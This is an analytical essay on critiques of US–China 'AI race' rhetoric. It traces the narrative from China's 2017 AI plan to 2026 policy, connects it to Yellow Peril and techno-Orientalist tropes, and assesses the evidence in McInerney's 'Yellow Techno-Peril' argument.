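# Critiques of anti-China framing in AI race and AI safety rhetoric

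## The US–China AI race narrative and the four charges against it

In the race narrative, artificial intelligence (AI) development is a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. American politicians of both parties, technology companies and some people who work on AI safety have told versions of it since about 2017. Critics bring four charges against it: that it repeats old anti-Chinese tropes, feeds suspicion of scientists because of their ancestry, misdescribes what China's government is doing, and makes it harder to cooperate on the dangers of AI.

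The usual argument is roughly that the US and China want the same prize, that whoever takes it will hold a lasting advantage, and that China's government would use that advantage against democracies. America must therefore get there first, and anything that slows American companies down helps Beijing. Politicians rarely spell out all these steps. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said the US was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two months earlier, the Republican congressman Brian Babin had described a race that would depend on smart policy rather than government control in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026).

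Hawkish framing is a wider category that presents China mainly as an adversary to beat or contain, whether or not anyone uses the word "race". For example, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* that American officials cast the US as the superhero of the AI contest and China as its supervillain.

People who describe AI development as a race between the US and China disagree about what counts as winning. For some, it means being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across nearly all fields. They fear that the first country to do so would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals permanently. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI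 race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, this idea shaped the thinking of senior officials under President Biden. Several of Trump's advisers rejected it. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. The choice of goal affects export policy, because someone who fears a Chinese AGI will want to keep advanced chips out of China, while someone who wants market share has a reason to sell them there.

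### From China's 2017 plan to late 2026

Presidents from Nixon to Obama treated trade as a way to draw China into an American-led order, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. That changed in 2017, when Trump's first National Security Strategy described China's rise as an immediate military threat.

In July of the same year, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The drafters called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China. Readers in Washington had good reason to notice those lines. But the drafters also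 wrote about an ageing population, medical care and the courts, conceded that China lagged in high-end chips and basic theory, and asked for attention to safety risks. They wanted a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan by 2030. So the plan is good evidence that the Chinese state wanted to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence that it was racing to build a single decisive system.

American defence and technology circles immediately adopted the competitive reading. Transformer cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race. By 2019 this language had its first critics. The Intercept (2019) wrote that Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, had "put down the nationalist dog whistle" and openly called for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race. It complained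 that people who talked this way rarely explained why America should want to beat China at AI.

The narrative gained official standing in 2021 with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. Its chair, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Robert Work, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They also called it a competition of values, because China's use of AI for surveillance and repression set a "chilling precedent". But the commission held that the US could compete without ending joint AI research, as Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

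The rivalry became law through US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips, chip-making tools and related services to China. Chips matter because developers need very large numbers of them to train and run advanced AI, and few companies can make the best ones. Under the rules of 7 October 2022, sellers needed a licence to ship certain high-performance chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for Chinese factories that make chips above a set level of sophistication. Officials would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories by default. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories produce advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses as the reasons for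 the rules. It does not mention AGI, but Transformer's account adds AGI as a further motive for officials who thought the first country to reach it would dominate for good.

The second Trump administration kept the race framing but changed the strategy. On 23 July 2025 it released *America's AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised it as a programme for American supremacy over China. The White House's official page for the plan describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan contains more than 90 measures and opens with a comparison to the space race, which Asia Times quotes. Yet that summer the administration let the chip designer Nvidia resume sales of one type of AI chip to China. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained that he wanted Chinese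 developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the chips.

The race narrative is as prominent as ever in late 2026. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety and presented AI as a contest with China that America has to win (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). He also announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and a week later he signed an executive order to make the change (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). American officials who say "super intelligence" may therefore mean only ordinary AI. In October, Trump unveiled a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate Washington's efforts (Gulf News, *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence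 Force' as US races ahead in AI*, 2026).

Over the same weeks, the two governments also reached agreements. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Before a November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports plans for a dialogue in which they would share testing methods. After the summit, he announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier in the year, he had written that the real threat to AI safety was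 letting any other country set the global standard.

### The critics

The objections come from four groups that do not have much else in common.

AI ethics researchers were among the first to criticize this narrative. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that build it, began an essay series on the subject in 2021. In the opening essay, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak called the dominant stories about Chinese technology "often Sinophobic" (hostile to China or Chinese people) and objected that they portray the country as a monolith. They wanted both Chinese and American actors held to account for rights violations, and they argued that this portrayal obscures the Chinese workers and citizens who resist such abuses.

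Scholars of Asian American history and anti-Asian racism connect this language with the Yellow Peril, an older Western trope of East Asian peoples as a collective threat to Western civilisation. McInerney (2024) applies that argument to the AI race in *Yellow Techno-Peril*.

China specialists complain instead that Americans have not read the Chinese documents or looked at where the money goes. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party sees AI as an instrument for its economic, political and social goals over the next few years. Not all of these specialists deny that the two countries are competing, but they dispute that both are in a single race toward the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption.

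The last group consists of dissenters among safety advocates, the people and organisations mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Some prominent safety advocates, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, want the US to stay ahead of China. The dissenters think that this makes catastrophe more likely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" and warns that governments that believe in it may bring it about. The movement's funding is also connected to the disagreement. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also paid for two of the research organisations that it credits with shaping Biden's chip strategy.

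Ethics researchers and safety advocates often distrust each other's priorities. Ethics researchers worry about harms from systems already in use, such as surveillance, discrimination and the concentration of corporate power, while safety advocates worry most about systems more capable than today's. They therefore object to different cases in which companies have invoked China against regulation. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) documents the tactic's use against antitrust and privacy law. Safety advocates object to the campaign against a California bill on safety testing, whose opponents warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

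People on the other side regard the Chinese state as a real danger, whatever the faults of the rhetoric. The Chinese state here means the government of the People's Republic and the Communist Party that directs it, not Chinese companies, citizens or people of Chinese descent. Critics and defenders of the race narrative agree on more than their tone suggests. Even AI Now's 2023 paper, which criticizes the narrative, calls the Chinese government's record of surveillance well documented.

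### Four separate charges

The four charges are about different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Critics often make them together, but some could be right and others wrong.

The charge about tropes concerns words and images, so a critic has to cite texts, show that their images have a history as anti-Asian stereotypes, and show that such images are common. A few lurid quotations show only that some people talk this way. It also helps to compare this language with how American officials talked about the Soviet Union. If they used the same language then, it may be ordinary in great-power rivalry and have little to do with race.

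The profiling charge is that the race narrative contributes to suspicion of Chinese-origin researchers based on their ancestry or national origin instead of evidence about them as individuals. These researchers are scientists and engineers born in China or of Chinese descent, whatever their citizenship. Evidence of profiling has to come from court files, dismissals, visa decisions and surveys, ideally with a comparison to other people who did the same things. Most of the existing record concerns the China Initiative, a former Justice Department programme against economic espionage. Even a solid finding of bias would not show that the race narrative contributed to it, because governments suspected foreign scientists long before anyone spoke of an AI race. A claim by the investor Peter Thiel, reported by The Intercept in 2019, suggests how the two might connect. Thiel said that Chinese spies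 had already compromised Google's AI work, and an accusation like that, with no one named, could cast suspicion on any Chinese engineer at the company.

Whether the narrative is accurate depends on what the Chinese state wants and does. The relevant evidence is its plans, budgets, leaders' speeches and allocation of computing power. The answer also depends on which version of the narrative is being tested. Beijing did set out to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal the State Council published. The claim that it is racing to build AGI is much stronger, and public documents cannot fully settle it because a government could keep such a programme secret.

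The charge of lost cooperation is the hardest to prove because it concerns something that did not happen. A critic has to show that the two governments could have agreed on something, and that race talk, rather than the dispute over Taiwan, mutual spying or lack of interest, stopped them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She recalls a Chinese participant saying that its first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark at one meeting is limited evidence, but it suggests how race talk could hinder cooperation.

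The charges about tropes and accuracy can apply separately. The Chinese state does use AI to watch its own citizens, but a speaker can describe this in the language of infection and call for "clean networks" free of Chinese technology. Whittaker and colleagues count that hygiene metaphor as Sinophobic, and the fact can be stated without it. Transformer, citing reporting in the *New Yorker*, gives an example of a claim that may be false but doesn't use such a trope. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If there was no such project, Altman's claim was false and may have done harm. But he was attributing to a rival government the sort of crash programme that the United States had once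 run itself, and was not making a claim about Chinese people.

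## Yellow Peril and techno-Orientalism: meaning and history

Critics who see anti-Chinese tropes in AI race rhetoric take their terms from literary and cultural studies. These terms overlap, and a remark about China can be hostile, exaggerated or wrong without fitting any of them.

Orientalism is a broader term than Yellow Peril or techno-Orientalism. The literary critic Edward Said gave it three meanings in the opening pages of *Orientalism* (1978), which The Victorian Web reproduces. It can mean the academic study of the Orient, a style of thought that starts from a basic difference between East and West, or the Western apparatus for "dominating, restructuring, and having authority over the Orient". Said wrote mostly about the Middle East. Scholars of anti-Asian racism mainly borrow his second meaning, the habit of thinking of Easterners as a different kind of people from Westerners.

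Someone with Orientalist beliefs may find Asia charming or wise, but the Yellow Peril adds the fear that Asia is a racial threat. In the introduction to Billé and Urbansky's *Yellow Perils* (2018), the anthropologist Franck Billé traces the phrase to Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, who used it in 1895 after dreaming that a Buddha riding a dragon was about to attack Europe.

The newer term, techno-Orientalism, was introduced by two British media scholars, David Morley and Kevin Robins, in *Techno-orientalism* (1992) and developed in their 1995 book *Spaces of Identity*. They argued that Westerners had long treated "modern" and "Western" as the same thing, which became hard to believe once Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong, South Korea and Singapore had grown rich on advanced industry. In Morley's later summary of the argument, Western panics about an Asian economic threat make sense only against that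 background.

In *Technologizing Orientalism* (2015), Roh, Huang and Niu define techno-Orientalism as "imagining Asia and Asians in hypo- or hypertechnological terms", meaning with too little technology or too much. Critics of AI rhetoric usually use the term in the second sense, for depictions of East Asia as technologically advanced but inhuman, imitative or menacing. At a University of Michigan panel on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, the Asian American studies scholar Tara Fickle used it for a Western habit of associating East Asian technology with exoticism, futurism and dehumanization. McInerney's "Yellow Techno-Peril" combines techno-Orientalism with the older fear of Chinese domination.

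Sinophobia requires none of this imagery. Billé and Urbansky's contributors also found it outside the West, in Mongolia and Hong Kong. According to *Sinophobia Will Never Be the Same after Covid-19* (2020), it crosses national boundaries, so pointing to one's British passport is an inadequate answer to it. Xenophobia is hostility to foreigners in general. Nationalists put their own country first and may have no particular opinion of others. Ordinary rivalry is competition between governments for power, markets or security, and it can be bitter without any of these attitudes.

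The differences are easier to see in one case. Suppose that a Chinese company opens a factory for advanced chips. These invented reactions illustrate each notion:

| Notion | A typical reaction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | "The factory will supply China's army, so our military lead will shrink." |
| Nationalism | "Our country ought to make the best chips." |
| Xenophobia | "We should never depend on foreigners." |
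| Sinophobia | "You can't trust the Chinese." |
| Orientalism | "The Eastern mind doesn't work like ours." |
| Yellow Peril | "They are coming to take over the West." |
| Techno-Orientalism | "Their engineers are machines who copy whatever we invent." |

### Chinese exclusion and the recurring images

Four images recur in anti-Asian rhetoric: a people as a single mass, a rival both backward and too advanced, a nation whose character is to imitate and steal, and an emigrant who always remains a foreigner. American politicians used most of them in the campaign to keep out Chinese workers.

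One of those politicians, James G. Blaine, accepted competition with other countries but explicitly treated the Chinese as a menace rather than a rival. In an 1879 Senate speech in favor of Chinese exclusion, he asked whether to leave the Pacific coast open, "not to the competition of other nations like ourselves", but to people who would "inevitably degrade us". He said the choice was between the civilization of Christ and the civilization of Confucius.

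Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act in 1882. The National Archives' *Chinese Exclusion Act (1882)* describes it as the first federal law to keep out an ethnic group of workers on the claim that they endangered public order. The act banned Chinese labourers, skilled and unskilled, for ten years and barred courts from naturalising Chinese residents. Diplomats and other non-labourers could still come if the Chinese government certified them, though few managed to get certified. Congress extended the ban in 1892, made it permanent in 1902 and repealed it in 1943, when China was a wartime ally, but still limited Chinese immigration to 105 people a year.

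Senator John F. Miller of California, who introduced the bill in February 1882, called the Chinese an inferior race. According to Lee's *The Chinese must go!*, he also warned that white workers could not compete with Chinese workers' "machine-like" ways and "muscles of iron". A Seton Hall University history also quotes his phrase "automatic engines of flesh and blood". Roh and colleagues trace American techno-Orientalism to this picture of the Chinese body as expendable technology. The National Constitution Center, introducing Hoar's *Remarks on Chinese Immigration* (1882), judges that arguments about race far outweighed those about labour, though Miller's fear of competition for jobs may have been sincere.

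The contradiction continued in fiction. The British novelist Sax Rohmer introduced the villain Dr Fu Manchu in 1912. Fu Manchu kidnaps European engineers because China lacks their skills, yet Rohmer also gives him "all the resources of science, past and present".

The image of a single mass made immigrants seem no different from an army. Miller quoted the late President Garfield as finding Chinese arrivals "too much like an invasion", according to a report of the debate in Teach US History's *Miller's Speech*. The Supreme Court made a similar idea law in 1889, when it held that a country may defend itself against foreign aggression whether it comes from a state or from "vast hordes of its people crowding in". The Court repeated the passage four years later in *Fong Yue Ting v. United States*.

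Chae Chan Ping, who lost the 1889 case, had lived in San Francisco since 1875. He left for a visit to China in 1887 with a valid certificate of return, but officials refused to let him off the ship when he came back. Seton Hall University's *The Supreme Court upheld the discriminatory Scott Act* quotes the justices on "foreigners of a different race" who "will not assimilate with us". By then Congress had barred the courts from naturalising Chinese immigrants.

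The idea that imitation is part of a nation's character appears more clearly in Western views of Japan. *Genealogía del Tecno-Orientalismo* (Lozano Méndez, 2009) describes how Europeans dismissed Japan's modernisation in the decades around 1900 as mere copying and assumed that an imitation could never replace the original. An accusation that a named company stole a particular design is different, because a court can examine it. The accusation becomes a trope when the speaker treats theft as something Japanese or Chinese people do by nature.

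Billé adds that these stereotypes differ from much other racism, in which people call a group lazy, dirty or stupid. People who fear the Yellow Peril accuse East Asians of an excess of qualities that Westerners admire in themselves, such as ambition and hard work, so a compliment can carry the same message as an insult.

### Japan in the 1980s

The target of these fears has changed more than once. In December 1941, just after Pearl Harbor, *Life* magazine printed a guide to telling Japanese faces from Chinese ones, and described the Chinese more favorably. Four decades later, Japan was a close American ally and again a source of alarm. Its carmakers took sales from Detroit, its chipmakers overtook American firms in memory chips, and its investors bought American companies and buildings. According to an account that Billé quotes, Americans saw Japan as technologically developed but also as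 a "closed society" that stifled individual initiative. Some of the interest in Japan was admiring. An essay from Durham University on Japan's reputation for technology notes that neon-lit Tokyo helped inspire the look of the film *Blade Runner*.

In June 1982, two white autoworkers in Detroit, Ronald Ebens and Michael Nitz, beat Vincent Chin, a 27-year-old Chinese American drafter, to death with a baseball bat. In a 2021 essay in The New Republic, a critic of American policy towards China quotes one of the attackers as blaming people like Chin because "we're out of work". If the quote is accurate, the attacker treated East Asians as a single group and held a Chinese American responsible for the success of Japanese companies.

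Chin's killing is the most cited case in this literature, and scholars sometimes read too much into it. Roh and colleagues write that Ebens and Nitz saw themselves as Luddites destroying a machine that had come to replace them, but the remark The New Republic quotes is about jobs, not machines. The courts didn't settle whether the motive was racial either. Ebens and Nitz received probation and a fine for manslaughter. A federal jury later convicted Ebens of violating Chin's civil rights, but an appeals court overturned the verdict and a second jury acquitted him in 1987. The case is good evidence that fear of a foreign economy can lead to violence against Asian Americans, but poor evidence for the more specific claims of techno-Orientalist theory.

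Japan is still the critics' strongest comparison, because communism and military danger can't explain how Americans talked about it in the 1980s. An American who fears China today can cite one-party rule, the threat to Taiwan or a growing nuclear arsenal. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy that hosted American bases and threatened nobody with invasion, yet Americans described it in some of the same terms, as a disciplined mass that copied Western inventions and was about to own the future.

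Economic competition might explain the American panic about Japan in the 1980s. American companies had specific complaints, which did not depend on a Yellow Peril trope, about closed Japanese markets and chips sold below cost, and in 1986 the two governments signed an agreement on semiconductors. But other rich allies competed with American business without causing a comparable panic. West Germany ran large trade surpluses, and in the late 1980s British investors owned more of American industry than Japanese investors did. This suggests that race or cultural unfamiliarity was part of the explanation, although Japanese purchases in the United States were also growing quickly and included famous buildings.

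Alarm about Japan faded in the 1990s as its economy stagnated, and China became the new object of alarm as it grew richer. Critics take this as a sign that the same trope has moved to a new target. A sceptic can reply that Americans worry about whichever country is catching up with them. The history of the 1980s fits both accounts, so it doesn't by itself show that fear of China today is mistaken. Japan's later stagnation is also weak evidence of how strong China will become.

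### Whether the theory can be wrong

Roh and colleagues' definition is so broad that it is hard to say what would refute it. If it is techno-Orientalist to call Chinese technology either primitive or overwhelming, the only way to avoid the charge is to say that China is about as advanced as everyone else, which is false in some industries. Warren Liu, a contributor to their book, finds techno-Orientalism in a novel because it lacks Orientalist images. A critic who counts both the presence and the absence of these images as confirmation cannot be proved wrong.

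The 2010 political advertisement "Chinese Professor" shows how this works. In a Beijing lecture hall in 2030, a professor explains that America fell because of government spending and debt, and then says of Americans, "now they work for us". His students laugh. Billé compares the professor to Fu Manchu, which is reasonable given the smirk and the dream of domination. But Roh and colleagues also take the students' tablet computers as an implicit accusation that China stole American inventions, though the lines they quote contain nothing about theft.

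Defenders of the concept can answer that prejudice is often contradictory. Miller called the same people inferior and unbeatable in the same campaign, so a definition that allows for both describes something real. This answer is less convincing when a critic finds China portrayed as backward in one newspaper and as a menace in another, because Miller was one speaker using both views for one purpose.

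Scholars also disagree about how much continuity to assume. Some historians describe "Yellow Perilism" as a stable ideology lasting more than a century. Billé thinks this overlooks important differences. Around 1900, China was a weak country that foreign powers had forced into unequal treaties, and Westerners feared its supposed degeneracy, whereas they now fear its strength. A statement about China today may therefore sound like one from 1900 but express a different fear.

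A fairer test would fix the list of images in advance and then check how the same officials or newspapers write about a rival that isn't East Asian. A speaker describing rivalry without the trope would make claims about what a particular government wants and can do, and would say the same of any other state in its position.

Billé makes this kind of comparison with India, which had nearly as many people as China when he was writing and was growing fast, yet nobody spoke of an "Indian Peril". But India's economy was then only about a fifth the size of China's, and India wasn't challenging American power, so we would still expect that silence if alarm about China came from ordinary rivalry. Americans had also used similar racial language about Indians. In 1906, after seventeen Indian immigrants arrived in Bellingham, Washington, a local newspaper asked whether the town had a "Dusky Peril" and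 wrote of "Hindu hordes".

### The comparison with the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union makes a better test, because it was a nuclear-armed communist rival that most Americans thought of as European. Americans used much of the same language about it. Their leaders described the Cold War as a struggle over the future of the world, and Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. Many Americans had considered the Soviets technically backward until they launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. Soon afterwards, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap", although the United States was ahead. Americans also accused the Soviets of stealing technology, sometimes correctly, since Soviet spies had obtained atomic secrets from Los Alamos. Talk of theft, or panic that a rival once considered backward has suddenly pulled ahead, is therefore weak evidence of racism when it appears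 alone.

The treatment of emigrants gives critics a better case. In the 1950s, anti-communists mostly pursued people for their politics, many of them native-born, but Chinese Americans also fell under suspicion as a community. According to The New Republic, the FBI gave 40 major Chinese American associations 24 hours to hand over full membership records and photographs. The contrast isn't complete, because federal agents had rounded up Russian immigrants as suspected radicals in 1919 and 1920.

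Americans did not consistently treat the Soviets as fellow Westerners. George Kennan, the diplomat whose 1946 telegram from Moscow helped to shape American strategy, complained of the Soviet government's "oriental secretiveness and conspiracy". But in 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, described the Cold War as a fight within "the Western family". She said China would be the first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian", which critics pointed out overlooked Japan. Skinner was only one official, but she was helping to plan policy towards China and drew the racial contrast unprompted.

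## The argument that AI race coverage uses anti-Chinese tropes

Kerry McInerney made the most developed version of the argument about anti-Chinese tropes in a 2024 article in the peer-reviewed journal *Big Data & Society*. She had been a research fellow at the AI Now Institute, for which she also wrote an essay on AI nationalism, the idea that a country's global power depends on its lead in AI. Earlier critics had objected that "arms race" language makes AI less safe or gives large companies an excuse to escape regulation, but McInerney thought they had paid too little attention to race.

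Her argument has three premises. American coverage presents the AI contest as a clash between civilisations instead of a dispute between governments. It reuses techno-Orientalist images of a devious and technologically menacing rival. It also treats Chinese people, including Chinese Americans, as extensions of the Chinese state. She concludes that AI race rhetoric is a new form of the Yellow Peril, which she calls the "Yellow Techno-Peril". She accepts that the Chinese government commits serious abuses, so citing those abuses doesn't rebut her argument.

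### A clash of civilisations

The political scientist Samuel Huntington made the phrase "clash of civilizations" famous in 1993, when he predicted that conflicts after the Cold War would arise mainly between cultures. In such a conflict, he wrote, the question is "what are you?", and nobody can change the answer. McInerney worries that people who see the AI contest this way will think cooperation is pointless, because governments can negotiate over policies but not over what their people are.

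Her best example is Craig Smith, a journalist who worked as a correspondent for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In 2019, Smith suggested that China's advantage in AI might go back to Confucius, whose philosophy discouraged individualism and so left the government free to use data as it wished. Chinese citizens might grumble, he wrote, but they accepted controls "with a docility that surprises Western observers". This is very close to the old trope, because Smith explains a government policy by national character and describes more than a billion people as passive. It is also a poor explanation, since Taiwan and South Korea also have a Confucian heritage and are democracies with a lively tradition of protest. Smith could have pointed to one-party rule, under which officials decide what data to collect and can punish people who object.

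McInerney also quotes Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force, who argued in July 2023 that American military AI would be more ethical than its rivals' because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass", which not everybody has. Moore doesn't name China in the words McInerney quotes. Taken literally, he was dividing countries by religious heritage, which would put Japan, an American ally, on the less ethical side and Russia on the more ethical one. Someone worried about how governments use weapons would not divide them that way. Senator Blaine made a similar division in 1879, between Christ and Confucius.

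The commission's own report is a weaker example. McInerney objects to its description of the AI contest as a "values competition". But the two countries do have real political differences, and the commission tied the phrase to surveillance and repression by China's government. It could have written the same about Russia or Iran. McInerney grants that these criticisms of the Communist Party are legitimate, but complains that talk of competing values makes conflict look inevitable and exempts the United States from scrutiny. For instance, the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, said that AI should follow American values, such as "we don't believe in discrimination". McInerney calls this ironic in view of American slavery and the killing of indigenous peoples. Schmidt's remark is certainly self-flattering, but it is a form of nationalism that doesn't depend on any view of Chinese people. The AI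 Now Institute's 2021 essay on China similarly argued that talk of a "values war" between two countries implies that the rest of the world has no values of its own.

McInerney also finds racial thinking in biological metaphors, but here she overreaches. One of her examples is an article by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that compares military competition in AI to the way rival species evolve in response to each other. Scharre was explaining how biologists use the term "arms race" and warning about automation in war, and McInerney cites the same article elsewhere as a critique of arms-race language. She also quotes Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council think tank, who wrote that Sputnik had awakened America's "animal spirits". Economists have used that phrase since Keynes to mean confidence and the urge to act, and the rival in Kempe's sentence is the Soviet Union.

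### Images of China and suspicion of Chinese people

The article contains much less evidence of techno-Orientalist images. McInerney writes that coverage casts Chinese competitors as "untrustworthy, devious and brutal", but the pages on this point mostly cover the 1980s panic about Japan and other scholars' theories. Her main AI document there is the commission's report, which said that China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. That sentence expresses alarm about a rival but contains none of these images. Smith's image of docile citizens would have been better evidence.

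McInerney gives more evidence for the claim that Americans treat Chinese people as extensions of the state, though most of it concerns spying and universities. In 2018 FBI director Christopher Wray called China a "whole-of-society" threat, and McInerney quotes Donald Trump as saying that "almost every student" from China is a spy. She also discusses the China Initiative and a 2021 bill by Senator Tom Cotton and two colleagues that would have denied Chinese citizens visas for graduate study in science and technology.

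Cotton defended the bill by comparing Chinese students to Soviet scientists, whom the United States would never have let into its critical laboratories during the Cold War. This suggests he was thinking about rivalry between states, since he would have applied the same rule to a mostly European country. His bill would still have judged students by nationality, whatever they had done, but it would not have applied to Chinese Americans. McInerney moves quickly from restrictions on Chinese citizens to suspicion of anyone with Chinese ancestors, and evidence of the first isn't necessarily evidence of the second.

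She could answer that she isn't accusing Cotton or anyone else of personal prejudice. Her article treats race as a set of power structures and shared feelings that affect what people find natural to say, so a speaker with no ill will can repeat a trope. This is plausible, because most people who use a stock phrase don't know its history. But this reply makes it more important to count how often the tropes appear. If they belong to public language and not to a few bigots, they should appear across many texts, and more often about China than about comparable rivals.

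### What McInerney's method can show

McInerney analyzed the language of the coverage qualitatively and did not count the tropes. In 2022 and 2023 she received daily Google alerts for "AI arms race" and seven phrases that combined China and the US with terms such as "antitrust", "AI privacy" and "tech competition". She skimmed the headlines and added the articles that seemed relevant, mainly from American outlets, to AI Now's timeline of the arms-race debate. She doesn't report how many articles the alerts produced or what share of them contained a trope, and she had no sample that a second person could code independently.

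A reading like this can show that a trope exists, how it works in a particular passage, and that prominent people use it, in this case a three-star general and a journalist attached to a government commission. But it can't show how common the trope is. A search for "AI arms race" will return articles that use competitive language, and a researcher who then selects the relevant ones is likely to pass over dry reports on chip prices. Most of the passages McInerney quotes are also older than her alerts. Smith and Kempe wrote in 2019, and the commission reported in 2021, so she must have found many of her examples some other way.

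McInerney gives numbers for only one trend, the spread of the phrase "AI arms race." She cites Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, who reported in 2018 that Google results for the phrase had grown from fewer than 300 before 2016 to more than 50,000. This is good evidence that talk of an AI race spread very quickly, but it isn't evidence about racial imagery. Even a reader who accepts all of McInerney's examples can't tell from them how common such imagery is in articles about AI.

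### Studies that count

Other researchers have mostly measured things other than anti-Chinese tropes. *RheFrameDetect* (2021), for example, describes software that finds passages in which a writer frames AI as a competition. Its rules include a sentence about the Chinese company iFlytek beating Facebook and DeepMind in language-processing contests, but exclude one about the US–China trade war because it doesn't concern AI. This shows that race talk in news text can be measured, but the iFlytek sentence only reports who won and isn't anti-Chinese. Filling McInerney's gap would require similar rules for images such as the docile mass or the born imitator, applied to coverage of China and of another rival. No such study appears to exist yet.

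In *Digital technology races between China and the US*, Xie and Jiang combined a quantitative content analysis with a close reading of American coverage of Chinese digital technology. They organised the study around theories of globalisation and looked at political, economic and security concerns, not racial images. Yang and Zhang (2026) found that when major American newspapers cover science in China, they rarely write about the science itself and concentrate on its political, economic and social side. This supports the complaint that American reporters see Chinese research mainly as politics. *A Discourse Analysis on Fox News Coverage of China's Technological Rise* (2024) looks for techno-Orientalism directly, but its research question is how Fox journalists use framing to alter perceptions of China, which assumes that they do.

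A negative tone is hard to interpret without a baseline. According to *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), North American news stories about AI are more cautionary than those from other regions, in keeping with the general negativity of North American news. A critic who finds negative articles about Chinese AI should therefore compare them with articles about OpenAI before attributing the tone to an anti-Chinese trope. Coverage also varies with an outlet's politics. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a comparison of *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* by Nguyen and Hekman, who associated left-leaning papers with stories about fairness and inequality, and centre-right sources with competitiveness and national leadership.

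Gries and Crowson found in 2010 that most Americans distinguish the Chinese state from Chinese people and culture, and think better of the people and the culture. *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China* (2020) cites this finding, which is more relevant to McInerney's argument than the paper's own analysis. The paper used a language model to score the sentiment of 267,907 *New York Times* articles on China and compared the results with 101 opinion surveys, but it describes this analysis as non-causal. The 2010 finding suggests that hostility to Beijing doesn't automatically become hostility to Chinese people. It doesn't refute McInerney, because someone can draw the distinction in a survey and still distrust a Chinese colleague, and opinion may have changed since 2010.

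### DeepSeek and the Sputnik comparison

McInerney's material ends in 2023, so later events are a fair test of her argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that matched recent OpenAI models at a fraction of the cost. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and much of the press also treated the release as a story about geopolitics, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

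The Sputnik comparison is hawkish, but it is weak evidence of an anti-Asian trope because it comes from the contest with the Soviet Union. Domino Theory described the phrase at the time as a return to Cold War language about Russia. Russia is also still cast as an adversary in this debate. Transformer reports that Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, has argued that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Even a metaphor that isn't racist can mislead, and Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* warns that metaphors in technology news may raise people's fears more than the evidence warrants.

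In an article on the University of Michigan's website, Tara Fickle describes a "sense of cognitive dissonance" at DeepSeek's success among people who were used to thinking of China as a place that manufactures things and who now saw it innovate. If she is right, the old stereotype of China as an imitator contributed to the surprise. But the United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022 to hold its developers back, so a strong model built with less hardware was surprising whatever one thought of Chinese creativity. Commentary written before January 2025 could help decide between these explanations, by showing whether those who expected Chinese companies to fail gave chips or culture as the reason.

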